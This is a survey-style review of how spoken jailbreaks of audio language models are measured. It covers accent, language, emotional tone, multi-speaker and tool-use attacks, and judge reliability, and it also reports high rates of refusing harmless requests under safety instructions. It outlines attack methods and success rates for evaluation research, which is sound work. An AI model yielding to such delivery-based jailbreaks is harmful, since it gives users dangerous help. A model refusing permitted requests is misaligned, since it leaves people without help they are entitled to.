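Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, had tested languages one at a time a year earlier. They translated the 520 AdvBench requests into five languages and converted them to speech. They chose five open models that had refused almost all of the same requests in VoiceBench, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. These are the average attack success rates for clean recordings in five of the six languages:

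| Language | Text | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Italian | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| German | 3.9% | 12.3% |

In German, speech jailbreaks succeeded 3.1 times as often as text, a figure the abstract gives for multilingual speech in general. Across all six languages, the average success rate was 6.2% for speech and 3.9% for text, a ratio of 1.6. The effect also varied by model, and MiniCPM-o did slightly better with speech. VoiceBench had rated these models as safe, but its English recordings could not have revealed the German result.

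For accents, the team compared two kinds of synthetic English. Voices trained on accented English, from countries such as Kenya, Singapore and Australia, had an average attack success rate of 2.5%, close to the 2.0% for American English. The rate was 11.4% when voices built for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, read English text.

Software generated both kinds of speech, although the paper calls the first "natural". A voice built for Japanese may drop or replace English sounds in ways that no Japanese speaker would, so the 11.4% may reflect odd synthetic speech more than accents. The 2.5% is the better guide to how these models treat people with accents, and it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT‑4o refused equally across English voices from different countries.

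Deliberately distorting the recordings, for instance with echoes, raised the rates severalfold. Unlike OpenAI's warning about echoes, the study gives rates, although for other models and for effects the team chose as attacks. The team said it would publish the recordings but withhold part of its code to limit misuse.

Quality checks can also remove the speech that would test a model hardest. For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic recording that a speech recognizer transcribed with more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English recordings and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but only 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The check keeps bad recordings from causing failures, but it also leaves accented speech that is easier to understand than some of what a real assistant has to handle.

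*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* uses a single American voice for all its harmful requests. This makes its comparison of text and speech cleaner, but the paper doesn't test the effect of accents.

### Emotion and tone

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) tested whether prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech) affects refusals. They made synthetic recordings of 100 harmful requests in a neutral delivery and five others: panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. They dropped five requests, mostly because the recordings didn't match the text closely enough. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it and it contained a substantial answer.

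Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of the 95 neutral recordings. For each of the other deliveries, the number was between 28 and 38, with one attempt per request. All but the commanding delivery used the same synthetic voice as the neutral one, so a change of speaker can't explain the difference. Emotional wording mattered much less. When the team added urgent or angry phrases and had the requests read in a flat voice, 11 of 95 succeeded.

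This is strong evidence that delivery affects Qwen2-Audio, but it fits poorly with Jailbreak-AudioBench, where 19 of 20 sound edits made the same model give fewer harmful answers. The results may differ because Jailbreak-AudioBench edited finished recordings, whereas Qian and Li had the speech software read each request in a different style.

The results for other models are harder to interpret. Qian and Li give them as the share of requests that succeeded with at least one of the six deliveries, which allows six attempts instead of one. The last column below is a calculation of what six attempts would achieve if delivery made no difference and each had the same independent chance as a plain request:

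| Model | Plain text or neutral speech, one attempt | Any of six deliveries | Six plain attempts, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.2% | 46.3% | 23% |
| SALMONN | 5.1–7.2% | 39.8% | 27–36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3–3.4% | 21.2% | 13–19% |
| GPT‑4o | 1.5–2.1% | 15.8% | 9–12% |

Only Qwen2-Audio's result is far above what repetition could produce. Real repetition would succeed less often than the last column shows, so delivery probably has some effect on the other three models, but the study doesn't show how much. GPT‑4o's 15.8% is 15 requests out of 95, compared with the eight to eleven that the calculation would predict.

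The team also ran a small check with human speakers. Three people, some with accents, each read the same 20 requests, giving 60 recordings per delivery. Acted panic led to a harmful answer 25 times (41.7%), and a commanding tone did so 19 times (31.7%). Qwen2-Audio's rates for the synthetic versions were 40.0% and 30.5%, so synthetic emotion seems like a reasonable substitute here. However, the check used only 20 different requests, and the paper gives no result for the same people reading neutrally. Without that, the check can't separate the effect of panic from the effect of a human voice.

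In another check, the team played the recordings from a smartphone one meter away in a quiet room, which is closer to how an assistant on a table picks up its user's voice. This still produced some harmful answers, but at lower rates than sending the files directly. Qian and Li don't report the rates because they lack complete counts. The drop suggests that file-based results may overstate how much delivery matters in a real room.

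The most careful study of emotion has no public test set. Its data and code were withheld because of the risk of misuse, so other researchers can't run the test on a newer model.

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, a 2025 study, kept the words and the speaker fixed and varied the type and intensity of the emotion. Moderate intensity was often riskier than strong intensity, so a test that uses only obvious shouting or crying could miss this risk.

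*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* varied several features together, including language, accent, emotion and the speaker's apparent age. At least one variation succeeded for 45.8% of the harmful requests, averaged over ten open models, compared with 7.1% for plain speech. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts.

### Several speakers

A phone on a kitchen table may pick up a whole family. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, introduced SACRED-Bench, a public test set that includes recorded conversations between two synthetic speakers on harmful subjects. The tester plays a conversation to the model and types a question that is harmless by itself but refers to what the speakers said. The attack success rates were high:

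| Model | Harmful answers about the conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 61.4% |
| GPT‑4o | 53.7% |

The paper reports 717 conversations, but its overall averages are consistent only with 1,364, the same number that Liao and colleagues later used to test AEGIS.

The conversations explain only part of these rates. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team got harmful answers 58.0% of the time by typing the harmful instructions and 65.0% of the time with harmful speech alone. Combining the conversation with a typed question raised this to 78.6%. The Monash team had tested the same model with typed harmful questions and got no harmful answers, even with five attempts at each. The questions differ, but a gap that large suggests that the SACRED-Bench judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted far more replies as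 harmful. When Liao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge the same conversations, they got 42.5% for Qwen2-Audio instead of 96.5%.

The other two parts of SACRED-Bench contain overlapping speech and disturbing background sounds. For these, the model has to classify whether a recording is suitable for a listener such as a five-year-old. This tests whether it detects harmful audio, which is useful for a content filter, but not whether it refuses a request. The paper's headline figure of about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro combines all three parts. Even the conversation part doesn't quite match how people use a voice assistant, since they would normally ask the question aloud.

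### Tools and long conversations

An assistant that can send messages or make payments can do harm without saying anything harmful. Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, tested this with 736 spoken requests for harmful uses of such tools. They took them from AgentHarm, a written test for AI agents, and added versions set in India. The set has 256 requests in English and 480 in six Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. These are the refusal rates:

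| System | Design | English | Indian languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | Pipeline | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | Pipeline | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | Pipeline | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | Audio language model | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio language model | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | Audio language model | 7.5% | 15.3% |

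All six systems did much worse here than most models do on plain spoken requests, even though the team had explicitly told them to refuse harmful requests. When the team removed that instruction in a smaller test, the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama pipelines fell by about three quarters. Half of the requests also contained hints that made refusal less likely.

The pipelines look safer, but two of them use much larger language models than the audio systems, so the fairest comparison is between Kimi-Audio and the pipeline with Qwen3 8B. In English they differ by about four points, which could easily be chance with 256 requests. In the Indian languages, the pipeline refused 46.5% of requests and Kimi-Audio refused almost none.

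Kimi-Audio may not have understood many of those requests. On the harmless part of the benchmark, it chose the correct tool from a list 94% of the time in English and 65% in the Indian languages. VoiceAgentBench has no separate category for confused replies, so its refusal rate doesn't show whether a model carried out a harmful request or lost track of it. SpeechJBB's three-way scoring would have helped separate the two.

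The requests and code are public, and the set covers languages missing from most audio safety tests. But Jain and colleagues left out GPT‑4o and Gemini because of the cost, and they did not test background noise or live conversation.

VoxSafeBench also tests tool use, where an unsafe instruction can arrive in a tool's output, such as a retrieved message, and the user may never hear it. The models tested were much less likely to refuse an unsafe instruction that arrived this way than when the user spoke it.

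Tests are starting to cover longer conversations. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) measures refusals over up to ten rounds, using VoiceBench's recordings of the AdvBench requests. Because it picks a request at random for each round, it can show whether a model's refusals weaken as a conversation gets longer, but not what happens when somebody works gradually toward a harmful request, as in VoxSafeBench's multi-turn jailbreaks.

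### Interruption

*DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) found that when the user speaks can affect whether some full-duplex models refuse a harmful request. OpenAI noted in 2024 that interruptions had a similar effect on GPT‑4o.

Most of the public test sets can't detect the effects of interruption, because the user in them is silent while the model speaks. Playing the same recordings to a full-duplex model doesn't solve the problem, because whether speech interrupts a model depends on what the model is doing when the speech arrives. The delay before a reply varies between models and between attempts, so a second recording played at a fixed time might reach one model before it starts to speak, another in the middle of a refusal and a third after it has finished.

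Testers can still use recordings, but they need a program that plays them during a live exchange and logs when each side is speaking. *MTR-DuplexBench* does part of this. It can interrupt the model in every round, so testers can compare refusal rates with and without interruptions.

Many full-duplex tests check whether the model stops talking when it should and responds to the new question, but don't measure safety. *EchoChain* (2026) points out another limitation in one of them, FD-Bench, which fixes the user's lines in advance. A real person interrupts because of something the assistant has just said, and changes the next sentence accordingly. A simulated user could do the same, but then no two tests would contain exactly the same words, and differences between scores would be harder to interpret.

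### Children's voices

Children often talk to assistants before they can type well, but the large jailbreak sets contain few or no recordings of children. The existing tests concerned with young speakers mostly measure whether a model becomes more careful when the speaker sounds young.

Wang and colleagues had synthetic child and adult voices ask the same questions, such as how to use a power drill. The model should answer the adult but tell the child that a grown-up needs to help. The models were reminded that the speaker's identity might matter, but GPT‑4o‑Audio still answered the child directly every time. Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice in 90% of cases when asked, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a similar set with 11 child and 11 adult voices.

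These voices are synthetic too. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests of some other features, including angry speech, with human recordings and got average results within about three points of the synthetic ones. They did not do this for children's voices or accents.

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and Casal, 2026) did use recordings of real children, all under 13, and asked three models to judge the speakers' ages. Depending on the test, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers to audio put the child over 13. An assistant that relied on these guesses would sometimes give a young child answers meant for a teenager or an adult. Neither this study nor any of the other tests checks whether models refuse harmful requests spoken by real children.

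### Live commercial products

The commercial results above come from versions of GPT‑4o and Gemini that accept recordings through developers' software. None of these studies tested the ChatGPT or Gemini apps in live conversation, and *DuplexJail* used only open models. The results therefore leave out the apps' own filters and instructions, the phone's microphone and noise reduction, and GPT‑Live's second model.

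The software around a model can greatly affect test results. In Stewart and colleagues' project, a fault in one software library corrupted the recordings without warning, and the model that received them judged children aged 5 to 10 to be in their thirties and forties. During the same project, a provider replaced another model with a successor that refused almost every question about age. Testers of a live product would have to record the date and app version, and repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

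## How far can the scores be trusted and compared?

In 2026, two teams played the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to Voxtral Small. One team got harmful answers 46.8% of the time and the other 19.0%. The higher figure comes from Ceccatelli and colleagues, and the lower one from *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, by Feng, Liang and colleagues at National Taiwan University. Three models appear in both studies:

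| Model | Ceccatelli's team, average of five languages | Feng's team, English only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voxtral Small | 46.8% | 19.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 0.0% |

Language probably explains part of the gap, because most models did best in English. But the teams also used different speech software and different judges. Ceccatelli's judge counted any on-topic reply that was of some use for the harmful goal as a successful jailbreak, while Feng's counted only replies with specific, directly useful content. Ceccatelli's team also told the models to answer immediately, without preamble, which may have discouraged refusals.

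Even the close match for Audio Flamingo 3 may be partly luck, because the two teams tested it differently. The model tended to describe the recordings instead of answering them, so Ceccatelli's team had it transcribe each one and then reply to the transcript, while Feng's team gave it only the audio.

### More attempts, higher scores

Suppose that every attempt at a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*k*:

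| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The model is equally safe in every row, so rates measured with different numbers of attempts cannot be compared. There is also no reliable way to convert a rate for one number of attempts into a rate for another, because some requests succeed far more easily than others.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in well-known research on text models. One study reported that its jailbreak beat an older one by 89% to 31%, but it used the best of 392 replies to each question for its own method and a single reply for the older one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

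Chouldechova's team also put 160 questions to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with a setting that makes the replies vary a lot, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The study that introduced the questions had reported 31% for a single attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts may account for most of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

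The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna, a text model. The first, which rewrites the request, led 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the second, which puts the request inside a story, was allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the story method led 66% to 16%. The change also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

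The solution is to give the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak and publish the success rate for each number of attempts.

### Confusion that looks like safety

A judge that looks for harmful content counts a confused reply as safe, while a check for refusal phrases, like VoiceBench's, counts it as a failure.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, show how much this can matter. They tested text models in English and seven African languages, and put off-target replies in a category of their own. These are the results for GPT‑3.5:

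| Reply | English | African languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answer | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| Refusal | 56.3% | 17.8% |
| Off target | 3.8% | 44.1% |

By attack success rate alone, GPT‑3.5 was about equally safe in both sets of languages, but it refused less than a third as often in the African languages, and a large share of its replies there missed the point. If a later version understood these languages better but was no more likely to refuse, its attack success rate could rise sharply.

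Ceccatelli's team used the same three categories for speech. SALMONN gave fewer harmful answers when a request mixed two languages other than English, but it also carried out only 12.7% of the harmless requests in those mixtures and refused 69.2%. In a separate transcription test, it scored 3.8 out of 100 for getting the words right. A model that carries out so few requests of any kind will have a low attack success rate whatever its safety training. The team also follows JailbreakBench's rule of counting an empty reply as a refusal, so a software fault that returned nothing would count as one.

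One remedy is to test comprehension separately. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asks the model a harmless question about what it perceives in the input. Five language models vote on whether the answer matches the original request, and the attack success rate is then calculated only for inputs that the model understood. Suppose that a model understands 60 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 12 of those 60. Its attack success rate is 12% across all requests but 20% across the ones it understood.

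This correction can make models harder to compare, because two models may understand different requests and so be scored on different sets. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both understood and report how many each one missed. Pan's team also averages its results for speech with those for text, images and video, so the published averages don't show which model is safest as a voice assistant.

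### Judges disagree

The best current evidence on judges comes from text models. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three small models, with 50 requests each, and scored the replies in three ways. One method looked for refusal phrases, another used a trained classifier, and the third asked a language model to rate how specific and convincing the answer was. These are the attack success rates:

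| Jailbreak | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most effective jailbreak according to two of the methods and the least effective according to the third, the language model, which was probably closer to the truth. The team read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's method had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But the classifier isn't simply more lenient, since it passed every reply to the story jailbreak. The methods may also disagree partly because they chose among several replies in different ways. Nobody had checked the language model's ratings against independent human labels.

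*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked automated judges against 596 replies that people had labeled. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general language models raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed these models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time, so they may miss harmful replies from assistants that apologize and then answer anyway.

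*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. Four specialized judges did little better than chance when compared with its 6,642 human labels, including Llama Guard 3, which several audio benchmarks use. However, the title overstates the problem. To save effort, the team labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the obvious refusals. The result therefore shows that judges are bad at difficult cases, not that they get half of all replies wrong.

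Difficult cases matter more when a test allows many attempts, because each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the jailbreak that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

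Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The models still get different scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe replies that it flags by mistake | 16% | 30% |
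| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Testers can correct a model's score if they know how often the judge flags harmful replies (the catch rate) and safe ones (the false alarm rate). They subtract the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Model B has a reported rate of 60%, a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so its corrected score is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. To estimate the catch and false alarm rates, people have to label a sample of each model's replies, including some that the judge passed as safe.

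Human labels aren't perfect either. In SpeechJBB, the two human labelers agreed with each other 86.7% of the time, and the automatic judge agreed with them about as often (85.0%). The judge almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer.

Even a perfect judge would give misleading results if the questions weren't harmful. The 160 questions that Chouldechova's team put to Llama 2 include one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, the team found that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Amazon avoided much of this problem by screening its questions.

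### Recordings and real products

There is little evidence on whether synthetic speech distorts the scores. Qian and Li's check with human speakers gave rates close to those for synthetic speech, but it covered only 20 requests. Feng's team and the VoxSafeBench team both rejected recordings that a speech recognizer misheard, so their scores are a poor guide to how assistants respond to mumbling or a bad microphone. A sensible remedy would be to have people record a random sample of the same requests in their normal voices, and to publish both scores.

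The difference between a recorded file and a live product is harder to deal with, and even the developer versions of closed models are unstable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models because companies often change them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often got the testers' accounts suspended. Akinode and colleagues lost access to Grok‑3 and Grok‑4 partway through their study when the provider withdrew them. A closed model's score may therefore be impossible to reproduce even if the questions, recordings and judge are public. Testers can at least save the replies so others can score them again with a better judge.

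Testers could also play the same recordings to the app and to the developer version on the same day. The difference in scores would include the effects of the microphone and of the app's filters and instructions, and would give some idea of how far developer-version scores apply to the app.

### Ten models under the same conditions

Feng and colleagues avoided several of these problems by testing ten open audio language models with the same requests, speech software and judge. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and sent the models only audio. Three of their five jailbreaks reword the request and get one attempt each. The other two try up to 20 versions of the recording, changing the voice and language or editing the sound.

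The team also tested two defenses. One is VoiceShield, a filter that screens the audio before it reaches the model. The other is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. These are the average attack success rates, with refusals of harmless requests in the last row:

| Condition | No defense | Filter | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
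| Spoken text jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Any of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Any of 20 sound edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The paper presents 24.5% as the average under attack, but that figure includes the plain requests. The five jailbreaks alone average 28.0% without a defense and 7.7% with the instruction. Both averages still combine single attempts with sets of 20 attempts.

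The extra attempts alone don't explain the 45.8%. The team set the models to always output the most likely next word, so replaying the same recording would have produced much the same answer. The changes to the recordings must have mattered, although the results don't separate the effect of a new voice from that of a new language. False alarms by the judge probably weren't the main cause for every model either. With 20 sound edits per request, attacks on Qwen3-Omni succeeded for only one of 100 requests, so the judge can't have raised many false alarms about its replies.

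The instruction was the more effective defense overall, but with it the models refused 46.1% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Those requests deal with the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so the figure overstates how often the models would refuse harmless requests in everyday use. The rate is still high, especially since the instruction explicitly told the models to answer harmless questions about sensitive topics.

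The averages also hide large differences between models. These are four of the ten, without a defense:

| Model | Plain request | Role-play | Any of 20 voices and languages | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 86% | 66% | 1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 9% | 12% | 56% |

Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on plain requests is weak evidence of how it handles role-play. The model's true failure rate on plain requests could also be almost 4%, because the test used only 100 of them. MOSS-Audio 4B, which looks the safest under attack, refused more than half of the harmless requests. With the instruction, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51% for Voxtral Small, but only from 5% to 14% for MiDashengLM.

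*JALMBench* contains an even wider range for a single closed model. GPT‑4o‑Audio gave harmful answers to 3.3% of spoken questions with no jailbreak, and to between 5.7% and 91.1% under four kinds of audio jailbreak. One unusual model can also dominate an average. LLaMA-Omni's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.6% for typed questions to 58.9% for spoken ones. Across 12 models, that would account for about 4.1 of the 4.5 points by which speech was less safe than text on average, so the other 11 may have had almost no average gap between speech and text.

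Feng's comparison doesn't show how safe ChatGPT's voice mode or Gemini Live is, because it includes no closed model, live product or full-duplex system, and all its speech is synthetic. Nor can anyone estimate a product's score by subtracting an allowance for the company's filters from an open model's result, because a filter's effect depends on the attack. VoiceShield almost eliminated successful spoken text jailbreaks but barely affected the attack with 20 voices and languages. A company's own filter could be strong against different attacks, and outsiders can find out which only by testing the product.

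### What a comparable score must state

- **Questions:** which list and version the testers used, how many requests it has, and how they checked that each one was harmful.
- **Audio:** the speakers or speech software, the languages, any editing, and how intelligible the recordings were.
- **Model:** the exact version, the date, the instructions it received, and whether filters were on.
- **Attempts:** how many each request got, what counted as success, and the result for plain requests with the same number of attempts.
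- **Judge:** its version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels for each model.
- **Replies:** separate counts of harmful answers, refusals, and off-topic or empty replies.
- **Over-refusal:** the share of harmless requests refused under the same conditions.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval, and how much the result changed when the testers repeated the whole test.

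## Do developers now use or publish spoken safety tests?

OpenAI and Alibaba both published scores from spoken safety tests in 2026. OpenAI's scores appeared in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), released with GPT‑Live on July 8, and Alibaba's appeared in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), its September report on a real-time voice model. Alibaba took some of its questions from public lists, but both companies kept their hardest questions private.

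Three other documents from 2026 contain no safety scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), published in March, is a model card for a live assistant model. Its *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card published in August, covers translation and transcription models. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announces GPT‑Realtime‑2, a voice model for outside developers.

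| Document | Spoken safety scores | Public safety questions | Own safety questions released | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March | None | None named | Not mentioned | Two firms, for ability tests only |
| OpenAI, GPT‑Realtime‑2, May | None | None named | Not mentioned | None named for safety |
| OpenAI, GPT‑Live, July | Yes, on two private sets | None named | Not mentioned | External red teamers |
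| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.5 Audio, August | None | None named | Not mentioned | None named for safety |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, September | Yes, on public and private sets | Do-Not-Answer, in English and Chinese | No, attack sets are in-house | Five human testers, affiliation not given |

None of the five gives a score on AJailBench, JALMBench or any other public benchmark made specifically for audio jailbreaks. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have audio models, and any of them may have published such a score.

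### GPT‑Live's two test sets

OpenAI calls its new tests "voice-native" because it designed them around how people use voice assistants rather than around typed chats. The user set comes from recordings of people who had agreed to share their audio to help improve OpenAI's models. Before using a recording, OpenAI checked the person's permissions and removed personal information. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated requests from its safety policies, focusing on rare and borderline cases, and converted them to speech.

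The table compares GPT‑Live‑1, the version for paying users, with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

| Subject | User set: Advanced Voice Mode | User set: GPT‑Live‑1 | Synthetic set: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic set: GPT‑Live‑1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
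| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Illicit behavior is the category closest to what most public jailbreak tests cover. If each score is the share of acceptable replies, Advanced Voice Mode failed on 26% of the user set and 37% of the synthetic set, while GPT‑Live‑1 failed on 3% of each.

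OpenAI says it built each category of the user set around cases where the Advanced Voice Mode models were not yet giving ideal replies. It aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. The results therefore don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The choice of hard cases probably also explains why Advanced Voice Mode looks so much worse here than GPT‑4o did in OpenAI's 2024 tests, where GPT‑4o scored at least 0.93 in audio.

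Choosing questions this way also favors the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of questions, but on different ones. A test made only of one model's failures would give that model a score of 0 and the other a perfect 1, though neither is safer. The synthetic set is probably less affected, because OpenAI chose its subjects based on where it expected problems rather than on which replies had already failed. The improvement on illicit behavior was even larger on that set, so much of the improvement is probably real.

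Advanced Voice Mode's score of 0.96 on sexual content is oddly high for a test set built around its weak replies. OpenAI used the latest versions of the older models for the comparison, and it may have already fixed some of the original failures in those versions. A reply can also be less than ideal without being unsafe.

Free users get a smaller model, GPT‑Live‑1 mini. It scored lower than GPT‑Live‑1 in all six categories of the user set, though it scored 0.94 on illicit behavior, up from its predecessor's 0.60.

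### Where the two sets disagree

On emotional reliance, GPT‑Live‑1 did much better than Advanced Voice Mode in the synthetic set and slightly worse in the user set, where it scored 0.82 compared with 0.88. OpenAI notes that the drop is not statistically significant. This suggests that the category has few examples, because a six-point drop would normally be significant with more than a few hundred.

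The drop may well be due to chance, but the lack of improvement is harder to explain that way. On emotional reliance, GPT‑Live‑1 mini also scored higher than its predecessor in the synthetic set (0.89 against 0.72), but both scored 0.78 in the user set. Similarly, GPT‑Live‑1 gained 27 points on mental health in the synthetic set and none in the user set.

OpenAI explains that real conversations have longer histories, more ambiguous context and users who keep trying to steer the model. Synthetic requests test clear, deliberately constructed risks, and it says doing well on them "may not translate to production behavior". The same caution applies to most public audio test sets, which consist largely of single, unambiguous requests. Lists such as AdvBench also leave out emotional reliance almost by definition, since a person who depends on an assistant for company hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

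### What the GPT‑Live scores leave out

OpenAI does not make clear whether the models received the users' actual voices. It describes transcribing the audio, then generating the model's response, then evaluating it. If the model received only the transcripts, the user set contains real people's words but not their tone, accent or background noise. OpenAI may instead have made the transcripts for the judge. The synthetic requests did reach the model as audio, but in synthetic speech, so OpenAI may not have scored any test with real speech as input.

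Unlike the 2024 card for GPT‑4o, the GPT‑Live card does not include over-refusal scores, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

OpenAI also reports no score for noise or interruption, although GPT‑Live is full-duplex. Red teamers from inside and outside OpenAI did test altered audio, childlike voices, impersonation, speaker identification and scams, in several languages. They began before the model had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but it doesn't give the number of testers, attempts or failures.

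The red teamers worked without ChatGPT's outer safeguards, so they tested the model more directly than a customer could. Those safeguards are software that checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The scored tests included the second model that handles GPT‑Live's harder work, but OpenAI does not say whether the outer safeguards were also on.

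OpenAI doesn't mention releasing either set. It has good reason to withhold the user set, because people who share recordings to improve a product haven't necessarily agreed to let strangers download them. The synthetic set doesn't have this privacy problem, and OpenAI could give it to an outside evaluator without publishing it.

The July scores may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT‑Live‑1.1, the October update. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers on November 20, Beijing time, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers can choose which model handles the harder work, so two testers could send GPT‑Live‑1.1 the same recordings and get different results. Testers would have to report both models for their scores to be comparable.

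### GPT‑Realtime‑2

OpenAI released GPT‑Realtime‑2 on May 7 for companies that build their own voice products. When it announced the model, the company reported gains over the previous version on two public benchmarks: 15.2% on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning about spoken questions, and 13.8% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model can follow instructions and keep track of details through a conversation.

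The safety section has two short paragraphs and a note on data storage. OpenAI says that classifiers monitor live sessions and can halt some conversations, and that developers can add their own safeguards. It gives no refusal rate for the model or error rate for the classifiers. A company building a voice assistant could compare GPT‑Realtime‑2's reasoning with its predecessor's, but it would have to run its own tests to find out whether the new model refused more or fewer harmful requests.

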